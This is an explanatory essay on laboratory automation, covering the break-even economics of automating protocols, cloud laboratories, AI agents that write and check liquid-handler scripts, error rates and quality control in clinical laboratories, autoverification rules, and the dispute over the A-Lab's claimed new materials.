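Research laboratories that handled as many samples as hospital laboratories automated early. *Superior productivity in the laboratory and beyond* (Zenie, 1993) describes an environmental laboratory that tested groundwater from landfills and handled nearly 200,000 samples in 1991. It had to compete with independent laboratories on price, so it calculated the payback on each investment. It used its first robot to test for chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, because it expected automating that test to pay back the cost quickly.

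*Bioanalytical automation* (1994) argues for a robotic laboratory to analyse samples from drug studies. It projected that the cost per sample would fall from $60 to $38. Dividing the laboratory's cost of about $7 million by that saving gives a break-even point of roughly 318,000 samples, which the plan was to reach in less than three years. Higher volume would also have spread the cost of checking over more samples. An ordinary experiment at the time had 17 to 20 standards and control samples for 60 to 100 study samples, or about one check for every three to six. In an experiment with 500 to 1,000 samples, a similar number of checks would have been a much smaller share of the total.

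Discovery research seldom has such volumes, because its procedures keep changing. With the round numbers above, automating a protocol that changes after 20 runs costs $4,000 and saves $800. The long-tail argument rests on this arithmetic. Machines exist for nearly every step in an ordinary biology laboratory, and automation engineers think they could automate most protocols given the time, but these protocols are not repeated often enough to recover the cost. Low pay also raises the number of runs needed to break even, because a graduate student's hour costs the laboratory much less than an engineer's.

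The argument is much weaker for closed-loop laboratories, which get many runs out of one protocol. The Berkeley glovebox laboratory varied its recipes but used the same procedure for all 352 samples, and the OpenAI agent's 36,000 reactions on Ginkgo's equipment were also variations on one procedure. Answering a question such as "which mixture works best?" can take many runs of the same procedure, but if the next step in a project is a different kind of measurement, the laboratory has to pay the setup cost again. Researchers have sensibly used closed-loop laboratories mostly for the first kind of question so far, but the results are weak evidence of what it would cost to automate the rest of a scientist's work.

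### Cloud laboratories

Cloud laboratories tried to pool research work as reference laboratories pool blood tests. The customer specifies an experiment on a computer, and a company runs it with its own machines and staff and returns the data online. Max Hodak founded Transcriptic on this model in 2012, and Emerald Cloud Lab followed about two years later. The Guardian described them as the first laboratories that, in theory, anyone could use by paying online, although people still had to load the machines. Brian Frezza, a co-founder of Emerald, told the newspaper that its most active users did the work of ten scientists.

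Pooling kept the machines busy. On a marketing page, *Traditional Labs Present Barriers to Experimentation*, Emerald Cloud Lab promises more than 150 instruments and says it will add another of the same type whenever use of one passes 70%, a policy no university group could follow with its own equipment.

The model has done less well as a business. Transcriptic merged with a microscopy company and became Strateos. In April 2023 Strateos announced that it would concentrate on building private cloud laboratories at its customers' sites, and said it had completed multimillion-dollar design projects for two of the 20 largest drug companies. It folded the same year. Emerald has survived with about 170 employees, and Carnegie Mellon University built a $40 million laboratory on its software, according to Everett's *This Lab Allows Scientists to Conduct Experiments Remotely at Any Time*. But Becker's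 Hospital Review's *Digital biotech company cuts jobs, shuts down San Francisco offices* reports that Emerald planned to cut 30 jobs and move some operations to Austin. The company blamed a lack of suitable buildings in the Bay Area.

Price was one obstacle to outsourcing work to cloud labs. In an online discussion, *What's holding back outsourcing to cloud labs*, someone who runs a small non-profit laboratory put Emerald's price at $24,000 a month, discounted and billed annually. A rented bench with standard equipment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, cost $3,000 to $4,000 a month. At $100 an hour, the difference would buy about 200 hours of skilled work, more than one person works in a month. Emerald would be a bargain for a customer doing the work of ten scientists, but expensive for a group of two.

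Convenience also mattered. Early customers of Transcriptic had to buy their own enzymes, mail them to the company and pay to have them moved into tubes that its machines could handle. If an experiment failed, customers could not easily tell from a distance whether their protocol or Transcriptic's system was at fault. Doing a short experiment themselves could take less effort.

These complaints point to a difference between cloud laboratories and reference laboratories. ARUP's clients all want much the same tests, so ARUP can spread the cost of both the machines and the setup of each test across them. A general cloud laboratory can spread only the cost of the machines, because each customer brings a different protocol that someone has to make work for what may be a handful of runs. The companies that have done best avoid this by offering a short menu. Plasmidsaurus, which sequences plasmids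 (small rings of DNA), works like a reference laboratory: customers post a tube and get back a result. It built a large business on that one service before adding others.

Customers with high volume have less need to share an automated laboratory. Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site* that the drug company Novo, which had used Ginkgo as an outside research partner, decided in September 2026 to buy an automated laboratory from it. General cloud laboratories have therefore tended to lose their largest customers, who buy their own automation, and their smallest, who do the work by hand.

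Public money may now keep cloud laboratories going. In 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $380 million over four years to 20 teams that will form a national network of programmable cloud laboratories. The Astera Institute, a philanthropy, is adding at least $20 million. Subsidies can spread machines before the economics justify them, as those from the Japanese Ministry of Education did in the 1990s. Boston University (2026), a member of the network, reports that its cloud laboratory, which opened in 2018, ran 6,000 COVID tests a day during the pandemic. Its current studies, on subjects as different as fertility sensors and plant bacteria, have none of that repetition.

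### When an AI agent writes the protocol

The long-tail argument depends on the 40 hours of setup. If an AI agent can write and debug a protocol, the setup cost falls, and the break-even volume falls in proportion. Cutting the setup cost tenfold, from $4,000 to $400, would lower the break-even point from 100 runs to 10. The protocol that ran 20 times would then gain $400 instead of losing $3,200. Many ordinary research protocols run more than ten times before they change.

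Agents can already do much of the protocol writing. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) connected Anthropic's Claude models to software that schedules laboratory instruments. A scientist describes an experiment in ordinary language, and the agent looks up the available devices, drafts the protocol, submits it to an automatic checker and corrects any errors the checker reports. In one test, the task was a campaign to match a target colour by mixing four dyes. The agent produced the protocol and the optimisation program in about three minutes, and 33 of 35 attempts needed no correction. With three further prompts, 63 of 65 attempts were right the first time, and the scientist needed about a tenth as many actions in the software. One of the two failures was a missing line of code, and in the other the agent mixed the colours without first fetching a beaker.

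This work was done in simulated laboratories with predefined devices and tasks, so the result covers programming but not tuning a real machine. Other work has used real equipment. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that 53 teams used LabscriptAI, an agent that writes scripts for several makes of liquid handler, to produce 298 variants of a fluorescent protein. Bai and colleagues' quantum-dot system also did part of its tuning on real machines.

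Setup also includes choosing a method, which the 40 engineering hours don't cover. According to *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025), even a routine assay can take days of reading, comparing methods and finding tested reagents before anyone programs a robot. It describes an agent that searched the literature for suitable methods, wrote a detailed protocol with a plan for analysing the data, and turned the method into code for a liquid handler. Agents also need access to the relevant information. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, includes a task in which agents program a robot to join pieces of DNA. The agents kept looking for the kit manufacturer's manual, which their web tool could not retrieve, and the testers eventually gave them a copy.

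A script that runs may still get the chemistry wrong. *AEGIS* points out that none of the agents it reviews enforces the assay-specific rules a trained scientist would apply when reading the code. LabscriptAI's 55-task benchmark, for instance, measures whether the agent produces a script that can run. *AEGIS* proposes software that checks a script against the assay's rules before the run and monitors the robot during it. Until such checks are common, a scientist has to read the script or do a trial run, and the setup cost should include that time.

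The drop in setup cost depends on how many of the hours are spent at the machine. If half of the 40 hours is programming and half is tuning and trial runs, a tenfold cut in programming time alone leaves 22 hours. The setup then costs $2,200 and breaks even at 55 runs, which is a useful gain, but most of the tail would still have too few runs to break even. Agents also make manual work cheaper. The same software that programs a robot can calculate volumes, write instructions for a person at the bench and keep the laboratory notebook. If this cuts the cost of a manual run from $50 to $30, the robot saves only $20 a run, and even a $400 setup needs 20 runs to pay for itself.

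Automating rarely run protocols also saves only a modest amount of money. A group might use 20 protocols a year, running two of them 1,000 times each and the other 18 only 20 times each. At $4,000 a setup, it automates the two large ones and saves $72,000. If the setup cost falls tenfold to $400, it can automate all 20 and save $86,400, which is only a fifth more because the two large protocols account for most of the runs.

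For a closed loop, though, this calculation understates the value of automating rare steps. A single manual step in the middle of a cycle stops the machines until someone arrives, so overnight runs depend on automating every step, including those that would never recover their own setup cost. The gain from automating such a step is less idle time for the whole line, as it was with the automatic centrifuge loader. The Berkeley team left such a step to a person, but there is less reason to do so when setup is cheap.

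Agents would probably help cloud laboratories most. These companies could not spread the cost of adapting each customer's unfamiliar protocol across other customers, and an agent can adapt it to the company's machines without occupying an engineer. Boston University intends to use a system in which a researcher asks what would happen if a certain gene were put into a bacterium, the system designs a test that meets safety guidelines, and the researcher approves it with a click. Samples and enzymes will still take days to arrive by post.

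A tenfold cut in setup cost looks close for liquid handling, since agents already write the scripts and the remaining work is checking and tuning them on machines that report their own errors. At some point, instructing the robot will cost no more than briefing a technician, and automation will break even on a single run. Procedures that rely on touch, or on materials nobody has described to the software, will reach that point later.

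## Which errors automation removed and which it left

An automated run that gives a wrong result saves nothing, because someone has to repeat it or, worse, acts on it. Hospital laboratories have counted their wrong results since the 1940s. The counts fell sharply as machines took over the work, but each study counted something different, so the size of the fall depends on the studies compared.

### Errors in the measurement

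In 1947, about a decade before the AutoAnalyzer, William Belk and William Sunderman published a survey of how accurately clinical laboratories performed chemical analyses. The error rate was 162,116 per million results, or about one in six. In a 1996 survey, it was 12,904 per million, or about one in 77. Such surveys test only the measurement. The organisers send the same sample to many laboratories and count a result as an error if it is too far from the accepted value, whether or not it would have misled a doctor.

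Analysers probably account for much of that improvement, since a machine measures out and times every reaction the same way. But over the same half-century laboratories also began to run control samples every day, buy ready-made reagents and take part in proficiency testing, and it isn't possible to tell from the surveys how much each change contributed.

A year later, Witte, VanNess and colleagues (1997) reported a much smaller figure in *Errors, mistakes, blunders, outliers, or unacceptable results*. They compared 219,353 chemistry results with repeat measurements or other expected values and found 447 unacceptable results per million, about 98 in all. They counted a result only if it was off by at least seven standard deviations, or seven times the method's usual scatter. For a test that normally scatters by 5%, a result could be wrong by 30% and still not be counted. Most of the gap between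 12,904 and 447 must come from the definition, because laboratories cannot have improved 29-fold in a year.

### Errors in the whole process

A laboratory can measure a sample accurately and still report the wrong answer, for instance if the blood came from the wrong patient. Plebani and Carraro (1997), in *Mistakes in a stat laboratory*, counted errors across the total testing process in the section that handles urgent tests at the university hospital in Padua. For three months in 1996 they followed the results of four departments, including surgery and intensive care, and found 189 mistakes in 40,490 analyses, or about 4,700 per million. Three quarters of the mistakes did the patient no harm, but 37 led to unnecessary further tests and 12 to the wrong care.

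*Errors in a Stat Laboratory* (Plebani, 2007) reports a second count, made in 2006 with the same design. Doctors and nurses recorded any result they suspected, and a laboratory physician visited the wards every day to examine those results. Out of 51,746 analyses, the ward staff questioned 393, and the physician confirmed 160 as errors, or 3,092 per million. Of these, 99 (61.9%) were preanalytical, 24 (15%) analytical and 37 (23.1%) postanalytical. Ten years earlier there had been 25 analytical errors, so the numbers are too small to show whether the analysers had become more reliable.

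Much of the improvement in Padua had little to do with machines. When a nurse draws blood too close to a drip, the fluid dilutes the sample, and the analyser accurately measures the mixture. Mrazek and colleagues recount that such samples fell from 20.6% to 1.9% between the two studies, and that the Padua team credited corrective actions. If these percentages are shares of all errors, the number of diluted samples fell from about 39 to 3, which accounts for more than half of the drop in the overall error rate.

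The Padua figures and the earlier survey series both give errors per million, but they can't be read as one series. In 1996, when the two overlap, the survey found 12,904 measurement errors per million and Padua found about 620. Much of this 20-fold gap probably comes from how the errors were found. The surveys checked every answer against a known value, while the Padua physician checked only the results that somebody on a ward had found odd.

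The largest recent count comes from a core laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis. *Pre-analytical phase errors constitute the vast majority of errors* (Lin, 2025) reports 87,317 errors among 37.7 million results there from January 2022 to May 2023, or about 2,300 per million. The staff drew on technologists' interventions, hospital incident reports and automated reports from the information system. They classed 98.4% of the errors as preanalytical, 0.5% as analytical and 1.1% as postanalytical.

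Almost 70% of the errors in St. Louis were haemolysis, or burst blood cells. Laboratories can run the optical check on every sample, so they can count cases that no nurse would have suspected. This better detection pushed up the preanalytical share. Excluding haemolysis, the overall error rate is about 700 per million, and 94.6% of those errors are still preanalytical.

| Count | What counted as an error | Errors per million | Before, during and after the measurement |
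|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 survey | Answer too far from the accepted value | 162,116 | Measurement only |
| 1996 survey | Answer too far from the accepted value | 12,904 | Measurement only |
| Witte and colleagues, 1997 | Result off by seven standard deviations or more | 447 | Measurement only |
| Padua, 1996 | Confirmed mistake in tests from four departments | 4,700 | 68.2%, 13.3%, 18.5% |
| Padua, 2006 | Suspicion on the ward, confirmed by a laboratory physician | 3,092 | 61.9%, 15%, 23.1% |
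| St. Louis, 2022–23 | Problem found by technologists, hospital staff or software | 2,300 | 98.4%, 0.5%, 1.1% |

The error rate depends heavily on how broadly a laboratory defines an error. *Streamlining Molecular and Serology Laboratory Operations* reports errors in 2,449 of 12,236 samples, one in five, in a laboratory that counted late arrival as an error. Even so, 92% of the errors were preanalytical. The preanalytical share is also high in voluntary reports, which depend on what staff choose to write down. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, summarises a Dutch study of 327 such reports in which 77% of the errors were preanalytical and 59% came mainly from human factors.

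### Lost and mislabelled tubes

ARUP, the Utah reference laboratory, has tracked lost specimens since before it had any automation. Hawker gives the loss rate and monthly volume for four years, and multiplying the two gives the number lost each month.

| Year | Specimens a month | Lost per 100,000 | Lost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 35,000 | 65 | 23 |
| 1998 | 200,000 | 11 | 22 |
| 2003 | 450,000 | 6 | 27 |
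| 2009 | 949,000 | Under 2 | Under 19 |

ARUP's first track, with four automated sorters, dates from 17 November 1998, according to Hawker's *Automation and Process Re-Engineering are Required to Achieve Six-Sigma Quality*. Unless the 1998 figure covers only the last six weeks of that year, the rate of lost specimens had fallen from 65 to about 11, more than 85% of the whole decline, before the sorters could have had much effect. In 1992 the laboratory had introduced checklists of places to look for a missing tube. In 1997 it adopted standard tubes and single-piece flow, in which a worker finishes one specimen before picking up the next. It also stopped its testing sections from telling clients directly that a specimen was lost. That rule may have changed how many losses were counted as well as how many occurred, since people who have to search before reporting a loss will find some of the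 tubes.

The comparison favours automation more in proportional terms. The rate fell about sixfold before the track and at least another fivefold after it, while the volume grew almost fivefold. On Hawker's scale, clear procedures and training can reduce errors to about one in 1,000, checklists and retraining to one in 10,000, and standardisation to one in 100,000, while only automation and better software can reduce them further. ARUP's numbers roughly fit this scale, with about one specimen in 9,000 lost just before the track.

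After 1998, ARUP kept making cheap changes alongside the expensive ones, such as putting raised edges on workbenches so that tubes could not roll off and covering waste bins to leave only a narrow slit. ARUP's *Achieving Six Sigma Levels in the Laboratory* credits automation with the largest part of the improvement, but notes that the stages overlapped too much to judge any one of them alone. About 15 to 18% of specimens did not suit the track, so staff sorted them by hand, reading an abbreviated destination off each label. One of the clearest gains came in 2009–10, when the laboratory gave these staff a system that lights up the right bin, and losses across the laboratory halved. If the lights caused that drop, at least half of the earlier losses had come from the small share of tubes that people still sorted.

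ARUP had believed that its staff mislabelled about one specimen in 10,000 and that later inspections caught about 95% of those errors. *How We Achieved Six-Sigma Performance in Our Automated Lab* (Hawker, 2013) describes a robot that lifts each tube and photographs it from four sides. Software then compares the patient's name on the client's label with the name in the information system. Among 1,593,078 tubes, this system led to the discovery of 199 wrong labels, or one in 8,005, which was close to the expected rate. Staff had found only 100 of them before testing, about half instead of the expected 95%, and ARUP had to correct 25 reports it had already sent.

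No track can correct a wrong label by itself. The barcode is readable, so the tube goes to the right analyser and a correct result goes to the wrong patient. In *New insights in preanalytical quality*, a 2025 European collection, Plebani, Scott and colleagues put identification errors at up to 0.1% of samples. Laboratories find most of them before reporting, but an estimated 10 to 20% lead to serious harm.

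### Errors that nobody notices

If an analyser drifts and reports every potassium result 0.3 mmol/L too high, a patient with a true value of 4.2 gets 4.5, which is still normal, so no doctor questions it. A study that relies on doctors to question results will find a swapped tube that makes a healthy patient look critically ill, but it will miss the drift.

In *A New Look at Italian Error Rates*, Westgard (2014) argues that the Padua studies taught laboratories worldwide to neglect the analytical phase. Westgard calls measurement errors invisible defects because imprecision and bias distort results that still look reasonable. A wrong label affects one or two patients, but a bad calibration may affect a whole shift's results. From one Italian laboratory's 2013 quality indicators, Westgard calculated totals of 18,977 preanalytical and 31,767 analytical defects per million.

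The preanalytical and analytical figures cannot be added together, because the preanalytical ones are shares of requests or samples and the analytical ones are shares of control measurements. About 13,900 of the analytical defects were failures of the laboratory's own controls, which often means the laboratory caught an error in time. Westgard admits that the list of preanalytical indicators was incomplete. The Westgard website also offers training and tools for quality control, so it has an interest in laboratories worrying about measurement errors.

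The remaining 17,864 are harder to dismiss because they are unacceptable answers in proficiency testing, which the laboratory had not caught before reporting. That rate is close to the 12,904 of 1996, almost 40 times the analytical rate that Padua's clinicians noticed in 2006, and well over 1,000 times the 12 per million in the St. Louis count. Some of the difference arises because outside schemes set tight limits and send processed samples, which can behave differently from fresh blood. Much of it probably reflects which errors each method can detect.

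Software that flags odd results can also miss errors that produce plausible values. *Factors associated with analytical errors in blood chemistry tests* covers 18 million tests from 2018 to 2022. Staff repeated 58,637 of them because the value was dangerous or differed sharply from the patient's previous one, and 1.66% of the repeats showed that the first result had been wrong. That is about 970 errors, or 54 per million tests, but it excludes any errors in the 99.7% of tests that nobody repeated. The highest error rates were for carbon dioxide (19.67% of repeats) and ammonia (16.53%). Carbon dioxide escapes from an open tube and ammonia builds up as blood stands, so some of the errors classed as analytical may be changes in the sample between the two runs.

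Even good controls miss some measurement errors. In *Errors in clinical laboratories or errors in laboratory medicine?*, Plebani agrees that analytical errors have fallen substantially but warns about interference in immunoassays. A few patients carry antibodies that react with the test and produce a false value. A control sample lacks these antibodies, so it passes even when a patient's result is wrong.

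The record therefore supports a weaker claim than the 98.4% from St. Louis suggests. Analysers made gross measurement errors rare, and most of the errors people now catch enter with the sample or arise when someone reports or uses the result. Small measurement errors may still be common. Tracks helped with handling inside the building, as at ARUP, but they don't extend to the bedside, where the worst input errors happen.

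### What enters a closed loop

Like a clinical laboratory, a closed-loop laboratory depends on things that come from outside the machine. Its reagent bottles correspond to labelled blood tubes, and each sample's history, such as how long it stood in air or what touched it, corresponds to the time and manner of a blood draw. A person or program must also translate a written method into robot commands, much as ward staff turn a doctor's intention into a test order.

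People still supply most of these inputs. King notes that a liquid-handling robot may do every transfer while a technician loads the plates, opens the packages and moves the samples. Mistakes here will probably be rarer than in a hospital, where hundreds of nurses each label a few tubes, but each mistake will do more damage. If someone at the Berkeley glovebox had put the wrong powder in a jar, every recipe that used the jar would have been wrong in the same way. Westgard's point about calibration applies to the inputs of a closed loop, because one mistake can distort a whole campaign.

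*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) reviews systems that work with materials such as gels and polymers. It concludes that these systems fail more often because of physical problems with materials and equipment than because the software optimises poorly. The software proposes mixtures that separate or clog the dispenser, and its model does not account for ageing reagents or instrument drift. The review ranks these failures but does not give their rates.

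Sample history matters more in a loop because the software acts on it. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for traceable measurements, conditions, sample histories and failures, since one false observation can distort later decisions. Hospitals have not solved traceability either. In a European survey that Plebani and colleagues cite, 70% of laboratories did not know exactly when the blood had been drawn.

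Unlike a potassium test, a failed experiment is ambiguous. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) separates a true negative, where the recipe was followed correctly but does not work, from an operational failure such as a blocked line. Software that mistakes an operational failure for a true negative will reject a good recipe and stop searching in that area. The A-Lab's first campaign made 41 of its 58 targets, by the count before a later correction. *AEGIS* cites that figure as a reminder that a completed run is not the same as a successful experiment, but the other 17 cannot all count as robot errors, because some of those targets may be hard to make.

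Measured failure rates exist mainly for the third input, the translated protocol, and they rest on very few cases. For *AEGIS*, Setty and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory collected 11 protocols for the Opentrons OT-2, a cheap liquid handler, from the manufacturer's own tutorials and library to serve as correct examples. Two contained a real bug that reused a pipette tip where it could carry material from one well to another. For example, a tip that has touched DNA can contaminate the DNA-free well that serves as the experiment's check for contamination. Like a wrong barcode, the bug produces no error message.

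The researchers' checker uses a language model with a list of 22 rules for particular assays. On a set of 24 protocols, 13 of them with planted errors, it scored 0.97, where 1 would mean no missed errors and no false alarms. A free model did as well as the best commercial one. But each planted error broke a rule on the list, so the score does not measure how the checker handles errors nobody has anticipated.

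Protocols that agents write tend to fail visibly at first. In *ABC-Bench*, the most common faults in scripts for joining pieces of DNA were wrong plate names and bad commands for the robot's gripper. The robot's software rejected these scripts, and the model corrected them in one attempt when given the error message. Sequencing confirmed that all three real experiments then produced the right DNA. This is a good start, but a process that failed half the time would still have a one in eight chance of succeeding three times in a row.

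*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) tests translation on 30 protocols. One model turns the text into structured steps and a second model checks them, with up to three tries. The pass rate depends partly on how strict the checking model is, just as the rate in the Padua study depended partly on how alert the ward staff were. *LabCompiler* (2026) also turns imperfect written protocols into workflows that software can verify, and its developers list further wet-lab tests as future work.

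Liquid handlers in the $100,000 to $300,000 class measure the pressure in each tip and can detect when one draws up air. The OT-2 has no such sensor, so *AEGIS* monitored it with a webcam and tested the system on planted faults, five of each kind. The system caught all five missing tips. In its default setting, it caught three of the five short measures of red dye and three of the five of yellow. With a vision-language model examining every well, it caught all ten. With water, it caught none of the five in the default setting and one with the model, because the camera cannot see clear liquid well enough, and many biological reagents are as clear as water.

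These tests measure how often a monitor catches a planted fault, not how often faults happen in ordinary use. The Padua and St. Louis laboratories could report errors per million because they knew how many clinical tests they had run. *LabRobFail* (2026) identifies the scarcity of large-scale failure data as an obstacle and injects faults into a simulated chemistry laboratory. Simulated faults can train a detector, but only logs from working laboratories can show how often faults occur there. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) proposes a central record of each device's settings, calibration and recent changes, so that software can catch what it calls implicit failures, which raise no error message but invalidate the results. Such a record would also let laboratories count these failures.

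The tools for checking inputs are improving quickly. According to Plebani and colleagues, machine-learning models already detect swapped blood samples better than older methods, by flagging results that do not fit the patient. In 2013, people had to look at about a quarter of the tubes processed by ARUP's camera system, mostly because of bad printing, odd fonts or handwriting across the name. Current AI models read such labels far more easily. A research laboratory with a few dozen bottles could photograph every one before each run, which would cost very little compared with a week of experiments with the wrong powder.

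## Quality control and the release of results without human review

A photograph can confirm that the right tube or powder went into the machine, but the result may still be wrong. Hospital laboratories guard against this by measuring samples whose values they already know. Many now rely on these checks and written rules to let software send most results to doctors without human review.

### Control samples and control limits

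A laboratory buys a large batch of control material, usually processed human serum, and measures it many times while the analyser is working well. The standard deviation (SD) of these readings shows how far they typically fall from their average. Suppose a potassium control averages 4.00 mmol/L with an SD of 0.05. If the laboratory sets its limits at 3 SD, it accepts any later reading between 3.85 and 4.15. On an analyser that is working well, only about one reading in 370 falls outside those limits by chance, so when one does, staff assume a fault, stop releasing potassium results and look for the cause.

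Control limits of 3 SD often miss small drifts. Suppose a laboratory measures two controls at every check, and its analyser drifts until everything reads 2 SD too high, which for potassium is 0.10 mmol/L. Each control now needs only one more SD of ordinary scatter to cross the limit, which has about a 16% chance of happening. The chance that both stay inside is 0.84 × 0.84, or 71%, so each check has a 29% chance of catching the drift, and the alarm comes on average at about the 3.4th check (1 ÷ 0.29). If the laboratory runs 500 patient samples between checks and the drift began just after a check, it will have released about 1,700 doubtful results by then.

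Tighter limits catch the drift sooner but also stop a healthy analyser more often.

| Rule for stopping the analyser | Catches a 2 SD drift, per check | Results released before the alarm, on average | False alarms, per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either control is more than 3 SD out | 29% | 1,700 | 0.5% |
| As above, or both are more than 2 SD out on the same side | 41% | 1,200 | 0.6% |
| Either control is more than 2 SD out | 75% | 670 | 9% |

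The middle rule, from a set that Westgard and colleagues published in 1981, shows why laboratories combine rules. Adding it to the 3 SD limit catches noticeably more errors than using that limit alone and causes almost no extra false alarms, whereas a 2 SD limit by itself would halt a healthy analyser at one check in eleven.

How much the 1,700 results matter depends on the test. A potassium result that is 0.10 mmol/L too high will rarely change a doctor's decision. A drift of the same number of SDs is more serious for a test whose ordinary scatter uses up most of the error that doctors can tolerate. Large faults are easier to catch. An error of 0.3 mmol/L is six SDs here, so the next check will almost certainly fail, but by then up to 500 patients' results may have reached the wards. Staff have to retest the affected samples and correct the reports. A laboratory can avoid this by holding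 every result until the next control passes, but patients would wait hours for results that are nearly always right.

### Averages of patient results

Laboratories can use patients' results to detect drift between checks. One person's potassium can't show whether the analyser has drifted, because people differ by far more than 0.05 mmol/L, but the average over many people changes little from hour to hour. Suppose one hospital's results have an SD of 0.4 mmol/L after the software drops the extreme ones. The average of 100 results then has an SD of 0.04 (0.4 divided by the square root of 100), so a drift of 0.10 shifts it by 2.5 SD. With an alarm at 3 SD, each new group of 100 patients has a 31% chance of revealing the drift. The alarm comes after about 320 results instead of 1,700, with no extra control material.

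The software recalculates the average after each new result, which is why laboratories call it a moving average. Haematology laboratories have tracked the average size and haemoglobin content of red cells this way since the 1970s, because these vary little from person to person. The method uses real patients' blood, which can react differently from processed control serum.

The weakness of checking an analyser against the average of patients' results is that it assumes the patients stay much the same. A batch of tubes from a kidney clinic will raise the average potassium even though nothing is wrong with the analyser. Rare tests are also a problem, because a laboratory that runs five a day needs almost three weeks to collect 100 results.

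### Release rules for a potassium result

Autoverification software applies its rules to each result as it leaves the analyser. A potassium result typically has to pass six checks.

1. Instrument flags. The analyser attaches a code if it detects a clot, an air bubble or too little liquid. Any such code holds the result.
2. Control status. The software releases nothing for a test whose latest control failed.
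3. Range limits. The analyser measures accurately only between certain values, and a result above the top of that range needs dilution and a second measurement. A separate limit stops absurd values. A potassium of 15 mmol/L, for example, is not compatible with life.
4. Interference. If the optical check shows burst red cells above a set level, the software withholds the potassium or adds a warning.
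5. The patient's last result. A rise from 4.1 yesterday to 6.3 today may be real, or the tube may hold someone else's blood. Laboratories call this comparison a delta check.
6. Agreement with other tests. Some blood tubes contain a potassium salt that binds calcium. If a nurse tips blood from one of these into a serum tube, the potassium comes out very high and the calcium very low, and the software can recognise the combination.

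Krasowski and colleagues (2014), in *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center*, followed the use of such rules in one American laboratory over 13 years. The share of results released automatically rose from 40% to 99.5%. The software released even most critical values, the dangerous results that staff must urgently report to the ward. Rates were lowest for a few drug levels, such as lithium and methotrexate, and for some antibody fragments, mostly because a person had to dilute the sample by hand. The rules also caught some very rare faults, such as an albumin result higher than the total protein. This is impossible because albumin is a protein, and it usually meant a bubble or a short sample.

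Few laboratories release as many results without human review. *Strategy for 90% autoverification of clinical chemistry and immunoassay test results* (Randell et al., 2018) describes an approach that relied on repeatedly revising the rules. Rates for blood counts and clotting tests are often lower, between 60% and 85%, partly because a person has to look at unusual cells under a microscope.

A high release rate measures saved labour but is little evidence of accuracy, since a laboratory with no rules would release every result. To check that the rules are safe, staff first feed the software made-up results just inside and just outside each limit and confirm that it holds the right ones. They then run it alongside the technologists on thousands of real results and compare the decisions. A disagreement is dangerous when the software would release a result that a person would hold, while the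 reverse only wastes time. Staff repeat the tests whenever the rules or the method change, and the laboratory's director has to approve them.

Comparing the software's releases with a technologist's judgement cannot rule out rare errors. If the software releases 3,000 results and a technologist objects to none of them, the rate of bad releases could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At 10,000 results a day, that would be ten bad ones. The technologist can also miss errors, because a result from a drifting analyser can look normal.

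There is no universal list of results that software must never release. Laboratories generally hold a result for human review after a failed control or an uncleared instrument code. They also hold impossible values, results that contradict each other, and any result that depends on expert visual judgment. Each of these rules guards against a kind of error that someone has seen before. Laboratories have decades of such experience with potassium testing, but a laboratory making a compound for the first time has very little.

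### How the A-Lab decided what it had made

Berkeley's A-Lab was in that position in 2023. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the lab's attempt to make 58 target compounds, mostly oxides and phosphates. Calculations by the Materials Project, a public database, and by Google DeepMind had predicted that all of them would be stable or very nearly so. For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed, mixed, heated and ground the powders, then measured the product by X-ray diffraction.

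In X-ray diffraction, the regular layers of atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays at particular angles, so each crystal structure gives its own pattern of peaks. For a known compound, software can compare the pattern with a measured one in a database. A compound that nobody has made has no measured pattern, so the A-Lab simulated one from the predicted structure. Such predictions usually overestimate the crystal's volume slightly, which slightly shifts the simulated peaks. According to the supplement to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), a machine-learning correction cut the average error in volume from 4.02% to 1.78%.

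Two machine-learning models then estimated which crystals the powder contained and in what proportions. Another program checked the estimate by Rietveld refinement, a standard method that adjusts a calculated pattern until it matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab recorded a success and stopped. Otherwise, another algorithm used the by-products observed so far to choose a more promising route.

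After 17 days and 355 recipes, the A-Lab was reported to have made 41 of its 58 targets, or 71%. Recipes derived from the literature produced 35 of them, and the algorithm that learned from failures found recipes for the other six. Only 37% of the recipes worked. The researchers made two more targets by regrinding or reheating samples themselves, which brought the claimed total to 43.

The refinement step had received little testing for this job. The program that controlled it was trained on eight diffraction patterns, all of lithium manganese oxide. The team then tested it on three mixtures of two common substances in known proportions, and it recovered the proportions reasonably well. Those mixtures served as control samples, but only for easy cases where the ingredients were already known. Training rewarded the program for reducing the mismatch between the two patterns, not for checking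 whether a different compound would fit just as well.

### The dispute over the 41 compounds

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 43 products and concluded that none was a new material. They found the automated refinement unreliable. They also objected that, for about two thirds of the products, the predicted structures gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In practice, two similar metals often share the same positions at random, and the result is frequently a known compound. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar diffraction patterns, so the known compound can be mistaken for the predicted one.

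Other groups have since met the same problem. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) points out that with powder diffraction, a chemist can judge disorder only by fitting both an ordered and a disordered model to the data. It adds that a compound missing from the main crystal database may still have been published. In one case it cites, a group made 7 of 16 database targets, then reported that 6 of those 7 were already known.

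The correction to the *Nature* paper resolved part of this. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026), a review of robotic science, gives the corrected score as 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, down from 71%. The larger change was a narrower meaning of "new". A laboratory that reliably makes compounds its software has never seen is still useful, and 63% at the first attempt is a good rate, but these results do not support the original headline, which was about discovery.

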